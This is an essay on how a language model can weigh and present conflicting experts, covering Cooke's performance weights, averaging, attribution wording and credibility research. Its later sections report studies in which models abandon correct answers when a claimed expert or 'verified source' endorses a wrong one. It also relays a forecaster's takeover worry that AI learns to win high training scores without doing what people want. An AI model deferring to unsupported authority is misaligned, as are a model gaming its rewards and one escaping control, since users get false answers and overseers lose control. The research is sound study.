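Supporters of equal weights argue that differences between experts' scores on a short test are mostly luck. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of Cooke's first 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the comparison used the scoring formula from Cooke's own model and the same questions that had set the weights.

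In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen asked how well the method works on questions not used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) reports that Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies, set the weights from the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two later analyses by Lin and Cheng reached different conclusions about whether there was a significant advantage.

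Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, another says 20 per cent, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50 per cent. If a tester removes one tails result, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32 per cent chance. Removing a heads result has the opposite effect, so each removal shifts weight toward the expert who is worse at predicting the missing toss.

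Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be less than one in five million.

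Performance weights scored better in these comparisons because they gave narrower ranges. Their average score for statistical accuracy was 0.43, slightly below the 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate source would average 0.5. For a reader planning for a battery price, a narrower range that is nearly as trustworthy is more useful. However, these tests still use Cooke's own formula, and Cooke helped to run them. Colson and Cooke also cite an analysis of 62 studies by Eggstaff and colleagues that used a simpler measure. It found that the middle value from performance weights was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of out-of-sample predictions.

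Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that each "expert" became a random mixture of several people, and repeated this 1,000 times. If skill didn't differ, average accuracy in the real panel should have exceeded that of 95 per cent of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences therefore seem real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues expect that they may be only noise in about a fifth.

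Better experts are harder to identify from a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke's panels typically use 10 to 15 questions. In a study of ice sheets with 16 questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split. Seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions the testers left out.

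Related questions make the problem worse, as they do for a forecaster's record. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, the usual test wrongly rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent.

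Research outside Cooke's method has found similarly mixed results. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (2026), König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues had 129 research teams submit methods for combining forecasts by 1,182 people over six months. Methods that used past outcomes, usually to measure each forecaster's errors, tended to be more accurate in politics and climate, but not in economics or sports. The teams were overconfident about their own methods.

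In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to study how much data statistically optimal weights need. They found that about 32 past forecasts per person were enough to trust the weights for inflation, while unemployment usually took 48. These weights need more data than a simple ranking would because they also depend on how correlated the forecasters' errors are.

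Overall, the evidence favours performance weights when organisers choose relevant test questions and every expert answers all of them. A language model usually finds only a few predictions, made by different people on different questions. In that case, it should keep the weights of similarly qualified experts close to equal. Shrinkage does this automatically, because a short record moves each estimate only a little.

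### When to average and when to choose

Suppose two experts estimate a battery price, and their errors are independent and average zero. If the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², the error of a plain average has variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4. The average beats the better expert if

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{4}<\sigma_1^2,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad\sigma_2<\sqrt{3}\,\sigma_1$$

Averaging therefore helps as long as the worse expert's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. If their typical errors are $10 and $15, the average has a typical error of about $9. If they are $10 and $20, it is about $11, which is worse than using the better expert alone. This comparison assumes that the model can identify the better expert. When it can't, averaging also avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one.

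Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If the errors of the $10 and $15 experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error rises to about $10.90, which is worse than the better expert's $10. The model could still gain a little by giving the better expert about 86 per cent of the weight, but it would need good estimates of both errors and the correlation to calculate that figure.

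A model doesn't need to average many experts to get most of the benefit. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) finds that for economic forecasts, five to ten people provide most of the gains from averaging. Who those people are can matter more. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), the gap in performance between crowds of elite forecasters and other crowds is much larger than the gap between prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, and polls that combine their stated probabilities. When good records exist, averaging several of the best forecasters is often a sensible compromise between trusting everyone and trusting one person.

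*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models were added. The same risk applies to panels of people, which is another reason to require credentials before averaging experts' judgments.

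Averaging best guesses works badly when they differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If three experts guess 100, 300 and 20,000, the average is 6,800, which is close to none of them. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that across 40 panels, averaging the experts' middle values was barely better than picking an expert at random. Its average error was about 23,000 times the true value, compared with 6.3 times for the expert with the best accuracy score in each panel. A few enormous misses dominate these figures, and Cooke chose the best experts using the same questions, so the gap is certainly exaggerated.

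A measure less affected by large misses gives a more useful comparison. By that measure, averaging the experts' middle values in the 49 studies produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their whole distributions with equal weights did, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights did. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the experts' full ranges. Errors with equal weights were about 13 per cent larger than with performance weights, but this was on questions that had helped to set the performance weights. A model should look for experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. If it finds only widely scattered guesses, it should use the middle one, which is 300 in the example above.

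### Objections to weighting by record

Forecasters can game their track records. They can make dozens of safe predictions, or publish opposite forecasts under two names and abandon the one that fails. The model can deal with safe predictions by giving credit only for accuracy beyond what past rates alone would achieve. Abandoned names are harder to handle. If B had got only 5 of 24 calls right, the rule would give B a weight of 0.36, but B could return to 0.55 by taking a new name. The model should therefore use a lower starting value for anonymous accounts, even though this is unfair to honest beginners.

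Experts can also try to game Cooke's test. Someone could give nine ranges too wide to miss and one that can't be right, and get the expected share of misses without knowing much. The informativeness score penalises the wide ranges. Aspinall and colleagues note that in the long run, experts get the best expected score only by stating their true opinions. This protection is weaker in practice because a test of ten questions is short.

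The rule doesn't exclude newcomers, who have no record. It starts them at the average for people like them, and B needed only three good calls to catch up with a professor. The blog post *Evaluating expertise* suggests other things to consider when a record is missing, including how much accurate feedback the person has had, how long they have thought about the question, and whether they gain from being right. These are reasonable grounds for adjusting a starting value slightly, but they are only indirect signs of accuracy, so results should soon replace them.

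Record-keeping also favours people who make short, quotable predictions. A chemist who writes that costs will fall if a certain material lasts longer may never produce a claim that anyone can score. A forecaster who starts at 0.55 and is right 75 per cent of the time can reach 0.73 after 200 calls, while an equally good chemist with no scorable claims stays at 0.55. Making many predictions doesn't raise the weight by itself, since someone who starts at 0.55 and gets 550 of 1,000 calls right also stays there.

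This problem is harder when the expert has strong credentials, because the rule can then reward vagueness. A's estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.57 because A made 24 checkable calls, while a professor who had avoided checkable claims would still be at 0.65. A model can partly correct for this by checking the professor's papers for forecasts. If it finds many, all too vague to score, it should lower the starting value somewhat, but it shouldn't do this to someone who simply hasn't made forecasts.

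The last objection is that credentials make experts accountable. A licensed doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose the licence, while an anonymous forecaster may lose only an account. The doctor therefore has a reason to be careful, which the model can include in the starting value. But a careful doctor isn't always accurate, because fear of blame may lead them to overstate a small risk. Accountability also matters for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A forecaster may predict better than a doctor whether a drug trial will succeed, but someone deciding whether to take the drug also needs a person who can examine them and is responsible for the advice.

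## Presenting experts in the answer

Suppose a model has concluded that the forecaster is somewhat more likely than the professor to be right about battery prices. The reader will see only a sentence or two about each person, so a badly chosen description can mislead them about how much to trust each one.

### Writing the introduction

Here is an invented example of a weak introduction:

> According to a prize-winning professor at a leading university, sodium-ion batteries are unlikely to be cheaper by 2030, though some bloggers disagree.

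Every word of this could be true. But the prize was for chemistry, neither side gives a reason, and the forecaster with 200 scored predictions has turned into "some bloggers". Suppose the model also knows that the professor studies the carbon used in sodium-ion cells and advises a company that makes lithium-ion ones. It could write this:

> An electrochemist who studies the carbon in sodium-ion cells doubts the cells will be cheaper by 2030, because the carbon is still expensive to make. The electrochemist also advises a lithium-ion manufacturer. A forecaster puts the chance at 70 per cent because new factories are opening quickly. The forecaster's published scores on 200 earlier questions about batteries beat a simple extrapolation of past rates.

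The answer should mention the professor's work on carbon because it bears on the claim, but leave out the irrelevant prize. A model can test each qualification by asking whether the claim would be any less likely to be true without it.

When a language model gives a reason for an expert's view, the reason has to be the expert's own. A model can write a plausible argument for almost any position, so it could easily supply one that the expert never made. If the expert gave no reason, the model should tell the reader that.

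When a model cites a forecaster's track record, it should give a source and state how many predictions the record covers and what benchmark they beat. The phrase "has an excellent track record" provides none of this. If the model scored the predictions itself, it should say so and link to them. It shouldn't write that a professor whose predictions haven't been scored "has no track record", because that suggests the predictions were poor.

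Unlike "experts disagree," the better version also shows where the two experts differ. One is thinking about the cost of a material and the other about the growth of production, so the reader knows what news to watch for.

The verb used to report an expert's view can imply a judgement of it. "Said" is neutral, while "pointed out" implies that the speaker is right and "claimed" implies some doubt. Wikipedia's style manual warns editors about both. A model that writes that the professor "points out" one thing and the forecaster "claims" another favours the professor without giving any evidence.

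### What a title does to readers

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. An article about whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved toward the article's view was 23 per cent with a trusted source and about 7 per cent with a distrusted one. Students learned the facts equally well in both cases.

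Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Later researchers found the sleeper effect only under certain conditions, but it is still a reason to be careful with warnings. If a model repeats a poorly supported claim and adds that the source is unreliable, the reader may remember the claim and forget the warning. It is usually better to leave the claim out unless the user asked about it.

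Chanthika Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviews five decades of such research. Credible sources were generally more persuasive, but the size of the effect depended on the message, the audience and the setting. In some experiments, the source mattered less when people learned who it was after reading the message. This modestly supports putting the reason before the name, as the better battery answer does, though the order may matter less in a two-sentence answer.

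An expert's title has the most influence on people who don't care much about the question. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had students listen to arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some heard that the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a high-school class. Students who thought the exam might affect them judged the proposal mostly by the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away judged it mostly by the source. Similarly, someone about to invest in a battery factory will probably read an expert's reasons, but a casually curious reader may notice only the expert's title.

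Citations can have a similar effect. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people AI answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

These experiments don't show that readers are wrong to be influenced by a source. Oppenheimer did know more about nuclear power than *Pravda*'s journalists. But an expert's title persuades readers just as well when it is irrelevant to the claim, and most readers rely on the model to have checked its relevance.

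### Experts as advisers

How much of this checking the reader should do depends on what role experts should play. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, contrasts two views. In the first, an expert is an *authority* whose word replaces the listener's own reasons. In the second, an expert is an *adviser* whose word is evidence that the listener weighs with everything else. Lackey argues that we should always treat experts as advisers.

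The main argument for authority comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you are wrong more often than an expert but sometimes overrule them. You do as well as the expert except when you overrule them, and then you are back to your own higher error rate, so you would do better to defer every time.

Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's view from politics to belief, supports it with experiments on rats. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75 per cent of the trials, so they are right only

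$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=62.5\text{ per cent}$$

of the time.

Lackey replies that a listener could defer every time without setting their own reasons aside, because the expert's word might outweigh them. A better policy than constant deference is to defer unless the expert's claim is highly doubtful, which requires the listener to keep considering their own evidence. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and a patient can see that this is absurd only by comparing it with what they know about pills. The authority view also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, as the professor and the forecaster do.

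Lackey is right that some exceptions help, but only if the reader picks them well. Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, and a reader overrules the expert on 10 of them. If the expert was wrong on 7 of those 10, the reader ends up with 74 right. If the expert was wrong on only 3, matching the expert's usual error rate, the reader ends up with 66. Overruling helps only where the expert is wrong more than half the time. Readers can probably recognize such a case when the figure is 4,000 pills an hour, but Raz's warning applies to anyone who overrules a chemist on a hunch.

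An adviser also owes the listener reasons. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who was off work when a patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda flatly tells the patient this. She may well know it is true, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it.

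A model that has read only a headline about the professor's doubts can't explain the reasons for them if the user asks. Before citing the professor, it should look for the paper or interview that contains the argument.

Many readers can't judge an argument about carbon chemistry, however well the model explains it. Lackey considers a similar objection, in which someone with no knowledge of forensic science asks an expert about gunshot residue and has to take the answer on trust. Lackey replies that such a person may still have evidence about the expert's reliability, and may reasonably give the expert's word enough weight to settle the matter. For these readers, the forecaster's scores and the professor's work for a lithium-ion company are more useful than the chemistry, so a good introduction includes both.

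Lackey also suggests judging experts partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen. This is less convincing, since a clear explanation can be wrong. It works especially badly when people read experts' reasons through a language model. The model rewrites all of them in its own fluent prose, so readers can't tell how clearly the experts themselves explain things.

### Rules for developers and editors

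In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

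In an earlier version, OpenAI said that to be objective on factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several significant views, it should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how well the evidence supports it.

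A view's acceptance among experts can conflict with the evidence for it. On the matrix multiplication exponent, the proof clearly outweighs what many researchers had expected. The battery case is harder. If most chemists share the professor's doubts, weighing by acceptance would give the forecaster half a line, but a record of 200 price predictions deserves more. OpenAI's wording leaves the model to decide between acceptance and evidence. Acceptance is useful mainly as a sign of evidence that the model can't examine, so it should count for less when the model can examine the evidence.

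OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. A user who sounds impressed by a professor hasn't asked for an answer that favours them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Wikipedia asks its editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many members of the public believe it. An editor may cite an expert's own website only if independent publishers have already published that expert's work in the same field. Under this rule, an editor probably couldn't mention the forecaster at all. The rule suits an encyclopedia whose volunteers may not add their own research, but a model that can read and score the 200 predictions doesn't need to follow it. A model would do well to adopt Wikipedia's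 ban on using self-published sources for claims about living people other than the writer, which applies even when the writer is an expert.

The BBC tells its journalists to give views due weight, and says this doesn't mean equal weight. Its editorial guidelines warn against false equivalence and allow judgements based on evidence. Suppose 18 of 20 battery analysts expect sodium-ion cells to stay more expensive and two don't. An answer that quotes one analyst from each side creates false balance, because it misleads readers about how the field is divided even if it represents both analysts accurately.

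One remedy is to report the competing claims and also where most experts stand. The communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Patrice Kohl call this weight-of-experts messaging when journalists do it. For the batteries, a model could write that 18 of 20 analysts in a survey expected higher prices, and give the reason the other two disagreed. It should add whether the 18 did separate work or all relied on the same cost model.

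Journalists often fall short of their own rules. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Time (2025) describes a reporter on a Sunday shift who has to write quickly about new dietary guidelines and calls someone known for having opinions on the subject. Reporters also rank sources informally, often putting university researchers at the top and think tanks, which they consider more biased, lower down.

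Time draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson to explain why quotations are convenient. "The professor doubts it" is true as soon as the professor has expressed a doubt, so the reporter can print it without finding out whether the doubt is justified. Language models can do the same, but they have less excuse, since a model with a search tool can usually check at least part of the claim quickly.

### An answer about AI risk, rewritten

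Suppose a user asks in December 2026 how likely it is that AI will take over in the next few years. This invented answer resembles many real ones:

> Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other top experts warn that AI will take over within three years. Some researchers are more sceptical and put the risk at around 20 per cent.

The three-year forecast came from Paul Christiano, who gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which is weaker than predicting one. Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that we don't know how to keep it under control. Field quotes no probability from Hinton.

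The 20 per cent figure is a different kind of mistake. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up the view of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as "around 20%". In the conversation, Erdil gave 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so quickly, without more computing power, that about ten years of progress happens in six months. He wasn't estimating the chance of a takeover, since AI could make that progress and stay under human control.

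A better answer might be:

> Nobody has a reliable probability for this, and people who work on AI disagree. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on making AI do what people intend and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. He worries partly that training rewards AI for high scores, which it is learning to get without doing what people want. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress, with full automation most likely around 2040. He sees a 10–20 per cent chance that AI will enormously speed up its own development within three years, because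 he thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is still weak. This isn't an estimate of the chance of a takeover, so it can't be compared directly with Christiano's warning. The three-year forecasts run until late 2029, so nobody's record on them can settle the matter yet.

The new answer leaves out Hinton's Nobel prize, which wasn't for forecasting, and his two famous predictions, which are too few to show much about his judgement.

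The answer includes Christiano's seat on the board. Field describes him as "formerly of OpenAI", which is accurate, but a model that read only that article would miss his current connection, which Gibbs (2026) mentions in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The seat doesn't show which way he might be biased, because a company could gain from seeming to build something powerful and lose from seeming to build something dangerous. The same uncertainty applies to Erdil's employer, so the answer names both connections and draws no conclusion from either.

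These three people aren't a fair sample of AI researchers. Two of them spoke at an event about AI's dangers, and Patel invited the third to debate someone who expects much faster progress. If the model can find a recent survey of many researchers about the same event, it should put the survey first and use these three to explain the reasons. The organisers' own descriptions need similar caution. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* promises "the world's leading AI safety researchers", but the page was also selling tickets, so praise for the speakers is to be expected.

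If a user wants a much shorter answer, the model can drop Hinton, who adds the least to what the others said, and give Christiano and Erdil one sentence each. It should still warn that their forecasts are about different events, because leaving that out would repeat the weak answer's main mistake.

### Being fair to the people named

Patel opened the debate by saying that Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, believes AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years *unless* AI companies slow down substantially. When a language model describes people, they are hardly ever there to correct it.

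Forecasts about AI are easy to distort because they usually have several parts: an event, a deadline, a probability and often a condition. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. A summary that drops the condition and replaces the ability with the act turns this into "a one-in-three chance that AI overthrows the government within a year", which is far more alarming. His definition of a takeover matters for the same reason. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes it in full: AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thinks a takeover would quite likely lead to many deaths, but his definition doesn't require them.

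Statements about someone's track record need even more care, since a false one can damage a career. "Her forecasts are usually wrong" is a factual claim about all her forecasts, and a model that has found only two bad ones can't support it. It could instead write that two of her forecasts from 2023 failed, and name and link to both. If a model's training suggests that someone has a poor record but it can't find a source, it should leave the remark out. It should also leave out unsourced praise, because an invented success for one expert makes a rival look worse.

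In an example from OpenAI's earlier Spec, a user asks the model to grade a proof by a student called Mike, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The score should stay the same. A model can test its own draft in a similar way by swapping the names of the two experts and leaving the facts alone. The draft was unfair if "warns" now seems too respectful for one of them, or if a conflict of interest it mentioned for one now seems too trivial to mention for the other.

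## How models defer to a claimed authority

Researchers have tested how models respond to authority by keeping a claim fixed and changing only who makes it. Some deference is reasonable, because a physician is more likely than a student to be right about medicine. Deference is worrying when a model that would otherwise answer correctly changes its answer because of a title.

### A physician, a student and the same wrong answer

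*Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Four of these lines endorsed the right answer and four endorsed a wrong one, and each set of four used people of four different ranks. The table shows the results for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 8 billion parameters. Without an added line, this model correctly answered 54.3 per cent of the questions in MedQA, a set based on medical exams.

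| Who endorsed an answer | Change in accuracy if the answer was right | Change if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

With the physician's wrong answer in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell to 18.7 per cent, worse than guessing among four options, and its confidence rose. Its accuracy also fell by nearly 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the correct answer. Two Gemma models lost 8 or 9 points in that case and gained slightly when the student endorsed a wrong answer, so some models may treat a beginner's support as a reason to doubt an answer.

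Qwen-2.5-14B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B were the three exceptions, and often became *more* accurate when someone endorsed a wrong answer. On algebra, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose from a baseline of 29.5 per cent by 18.5 percentage points when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 11.4 when a professor did. The endorser's rank still affected the size of the gain, but adding any line to the prompt seemed to help.

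The likely reason is that the experiment took the model's probabilities for the option letters straight after the question, before the model could reason. Phi-4 scored 18 per cent on the algebra questions, no better than guessing, so it had little knowledge to abandon when it deferred. The same problem weakens the finding that reasoning models defer as much as others. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 26 per cent on MedQA in these experiments, while Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, measured 77 per cent for the same model when it could reason first.

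*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that five models followed a wrong claim more often when several authorities backed it. They also followed it more often when it came after the question instead of before, by up to 9.9 percentage points, although the wording was the same. A model given three articles that quote the same professor could therefore become more likely to accept the professor's claim, even if the extra articles add no evidence.

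### When the user claims to be the expert

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. They asked each question first plainly and then with an added sentence in which the user claims expertise in the subject and confidently gives a wrong answer. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model then chose that answer.

| Model | Correct without the claim | Correct with it | Follow rate |
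|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% |

The follow rate slightly overstates deference because it includes questions where the model had already chosen the wrong option on its own. GPT-5 had done so on 35 of the 47 questions where it agreed with the user. It changed only 7 of its 1,201 correct answers to match the user's claim, while GPT-4 changed 698 of 939.

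Models tended to follow the user most on subjects they knew least about. GPT-4 followed 98 per cent of wrong claims about obscure facts but 43 per cent of those about elementary mathematics. For GPT-5, the figures were 9 per cent and zero. *Who Endorsed It?*, however, found that models were easiest to sway in mathematics. The two results are consistent if the models in that study were mostly guessing at the algebra.

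Christophe and colleagues found much more deference in medicine. Their score is the share of a model's correct answers that it changes to the suggested wrong one, minus an estimate of how often it would have picked that option by chance. When a user wrote only "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong option, most of the leading models tested scored between 0.00 and 0.04. When the user added "I am a Medical Expert", DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 0.04 to 0.27, Mistral Large 3 from 0.10 to 0.31, and GPT-5.2 from 0.03 to 0.17. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b reached only 0.05. The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at 0.05 or below, but its table gives 0.17 and an 11-point loss of accuracy.

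Larger models were better at resisting a plain opinion, but not one from a claimed expert. In the Qwen 3 family, the score for a plain opinion fell from 0.25 in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.09 in the one with 235 billion. When the user claimed to be a medical expert, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.38, meaning the larger model did worse.

Christophe and colleagues report that the reasoning versions of Qwen 3 are especially vulnerable to a claimed expert, because they use their reasoning to build a case for the expert's answer. A chart in the paper shows this effect, but the detailed results list identical figures for these models with and without the claim of expertise, so the size of the effect is unclear.

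*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's opinion sways models about equally whatever expertise the user claims. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) attribute this to the experiment's design, which described users by skill level instead of title and often matched them with unrelated subjects, such as a novice in statistics with a question about quantum computing. They add that models may discount what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim a title. Both points about the design are plausible, but the suggestion that models discount users' claims fits badly with the medical study, where users spoke for themselves and the title had a large effect.

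Models also differ in when a claim of expertise sways them. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), a user objected to the model's answers to economics questions, sometimes claiming to be an expert in the field. The claim made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B give in more often, regardless of how confident they were. It affected GPT-5.4 mainly when the model was already uncertain, which is closer to how a sensible person uses an expert's opinion.

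### Following a source and agreeing with a user

AI companies train their models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. This training may not help when the wrong claim comes from a web page. To test this, Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words. The researchers added the same wrong answer to the questions, introduced by either "According to the verified source, the answer is" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is".

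In seven of the eight models, the source's note changed between 45 and 88 per cent of correct answers to wrong ones. The table compares the two notes for five of the models on a matched set of questions.

| Model | Correct answers that the source flipped | Rise in wrong answers with the source | Rise with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
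| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The self-described expert had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but both models often followed the source. The two notes had more similar effects on Qwen3.5-27B, OLMo-3.1-32B and OLMo-2-32B. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both notes, though Kumar and Chopra could extract an answer from only about 77 per cent of its replies.

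The two notes differ in more than the speaker, because "verified" implies that somebody checked the answer, while "pretty sure" admits some doubt. To address this, Kumar and Chopra later ran a test that attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user. Three open models still shifted by 20 to 50 points more when the claim was attributed to the expert source.

#### Removing an internal direction

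To find out whether one mechanism produces both behaviours, Kumar and Chopra changed the models' internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. A direction is a particular pattern across such a list. The experiment had five steps:

1. Give the model many questions with and without the source's wrong answer, and record the activations at one layer.
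2. Average the activations for each version, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This is the source direction.
3. Do the same with the user's wrong answer to get the user direction.
4. While the model answers a question, remove the part of its activations that lies along one of these directions.
5. Try each removal on both kinds of prompt and count how often the model still gives the wrong answer.

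If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, full removal in the fourth step gives

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The model loses the information in the first number and keeps the rest.

If both behaviours depended on the same mechanism, either removal should reduce both by about the same amount. The table shows how much each model's rate of wrong answers changed.

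| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed it | Change when a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mostly affected prompts that cited a source, and removing the user direction mostly affected prompts that gave the user's view. The effects were only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction for the model's general assistant persona, to check that the other removals weren't just disrupting its usual role. Removing the persona direction had little effect on these three models. In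 OLMo-2 it reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so they drew no conclusion about that model.

The result is surprising because the two directions are so similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99 (identical directions would have 1). At 0.95, removing one direction leaves only about 31 per cent of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part encodes that somebody endorsed an answer and the small remainder encodes who it was, though they haven't isolated the shared part.

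Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers calculated the difference between the source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and added the remainder to the activations for the words of the endorsement, without changing the prompt text. Shifting a source's claim toward the user in this way closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap between source and user.

So a company could train a model not to defer to its users, and the model might still believe any page marked "verified". This matters for the battery question because a model that searches the web will find the professor's opinion in an article, where it counts as a source.

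### Sounding like an expert

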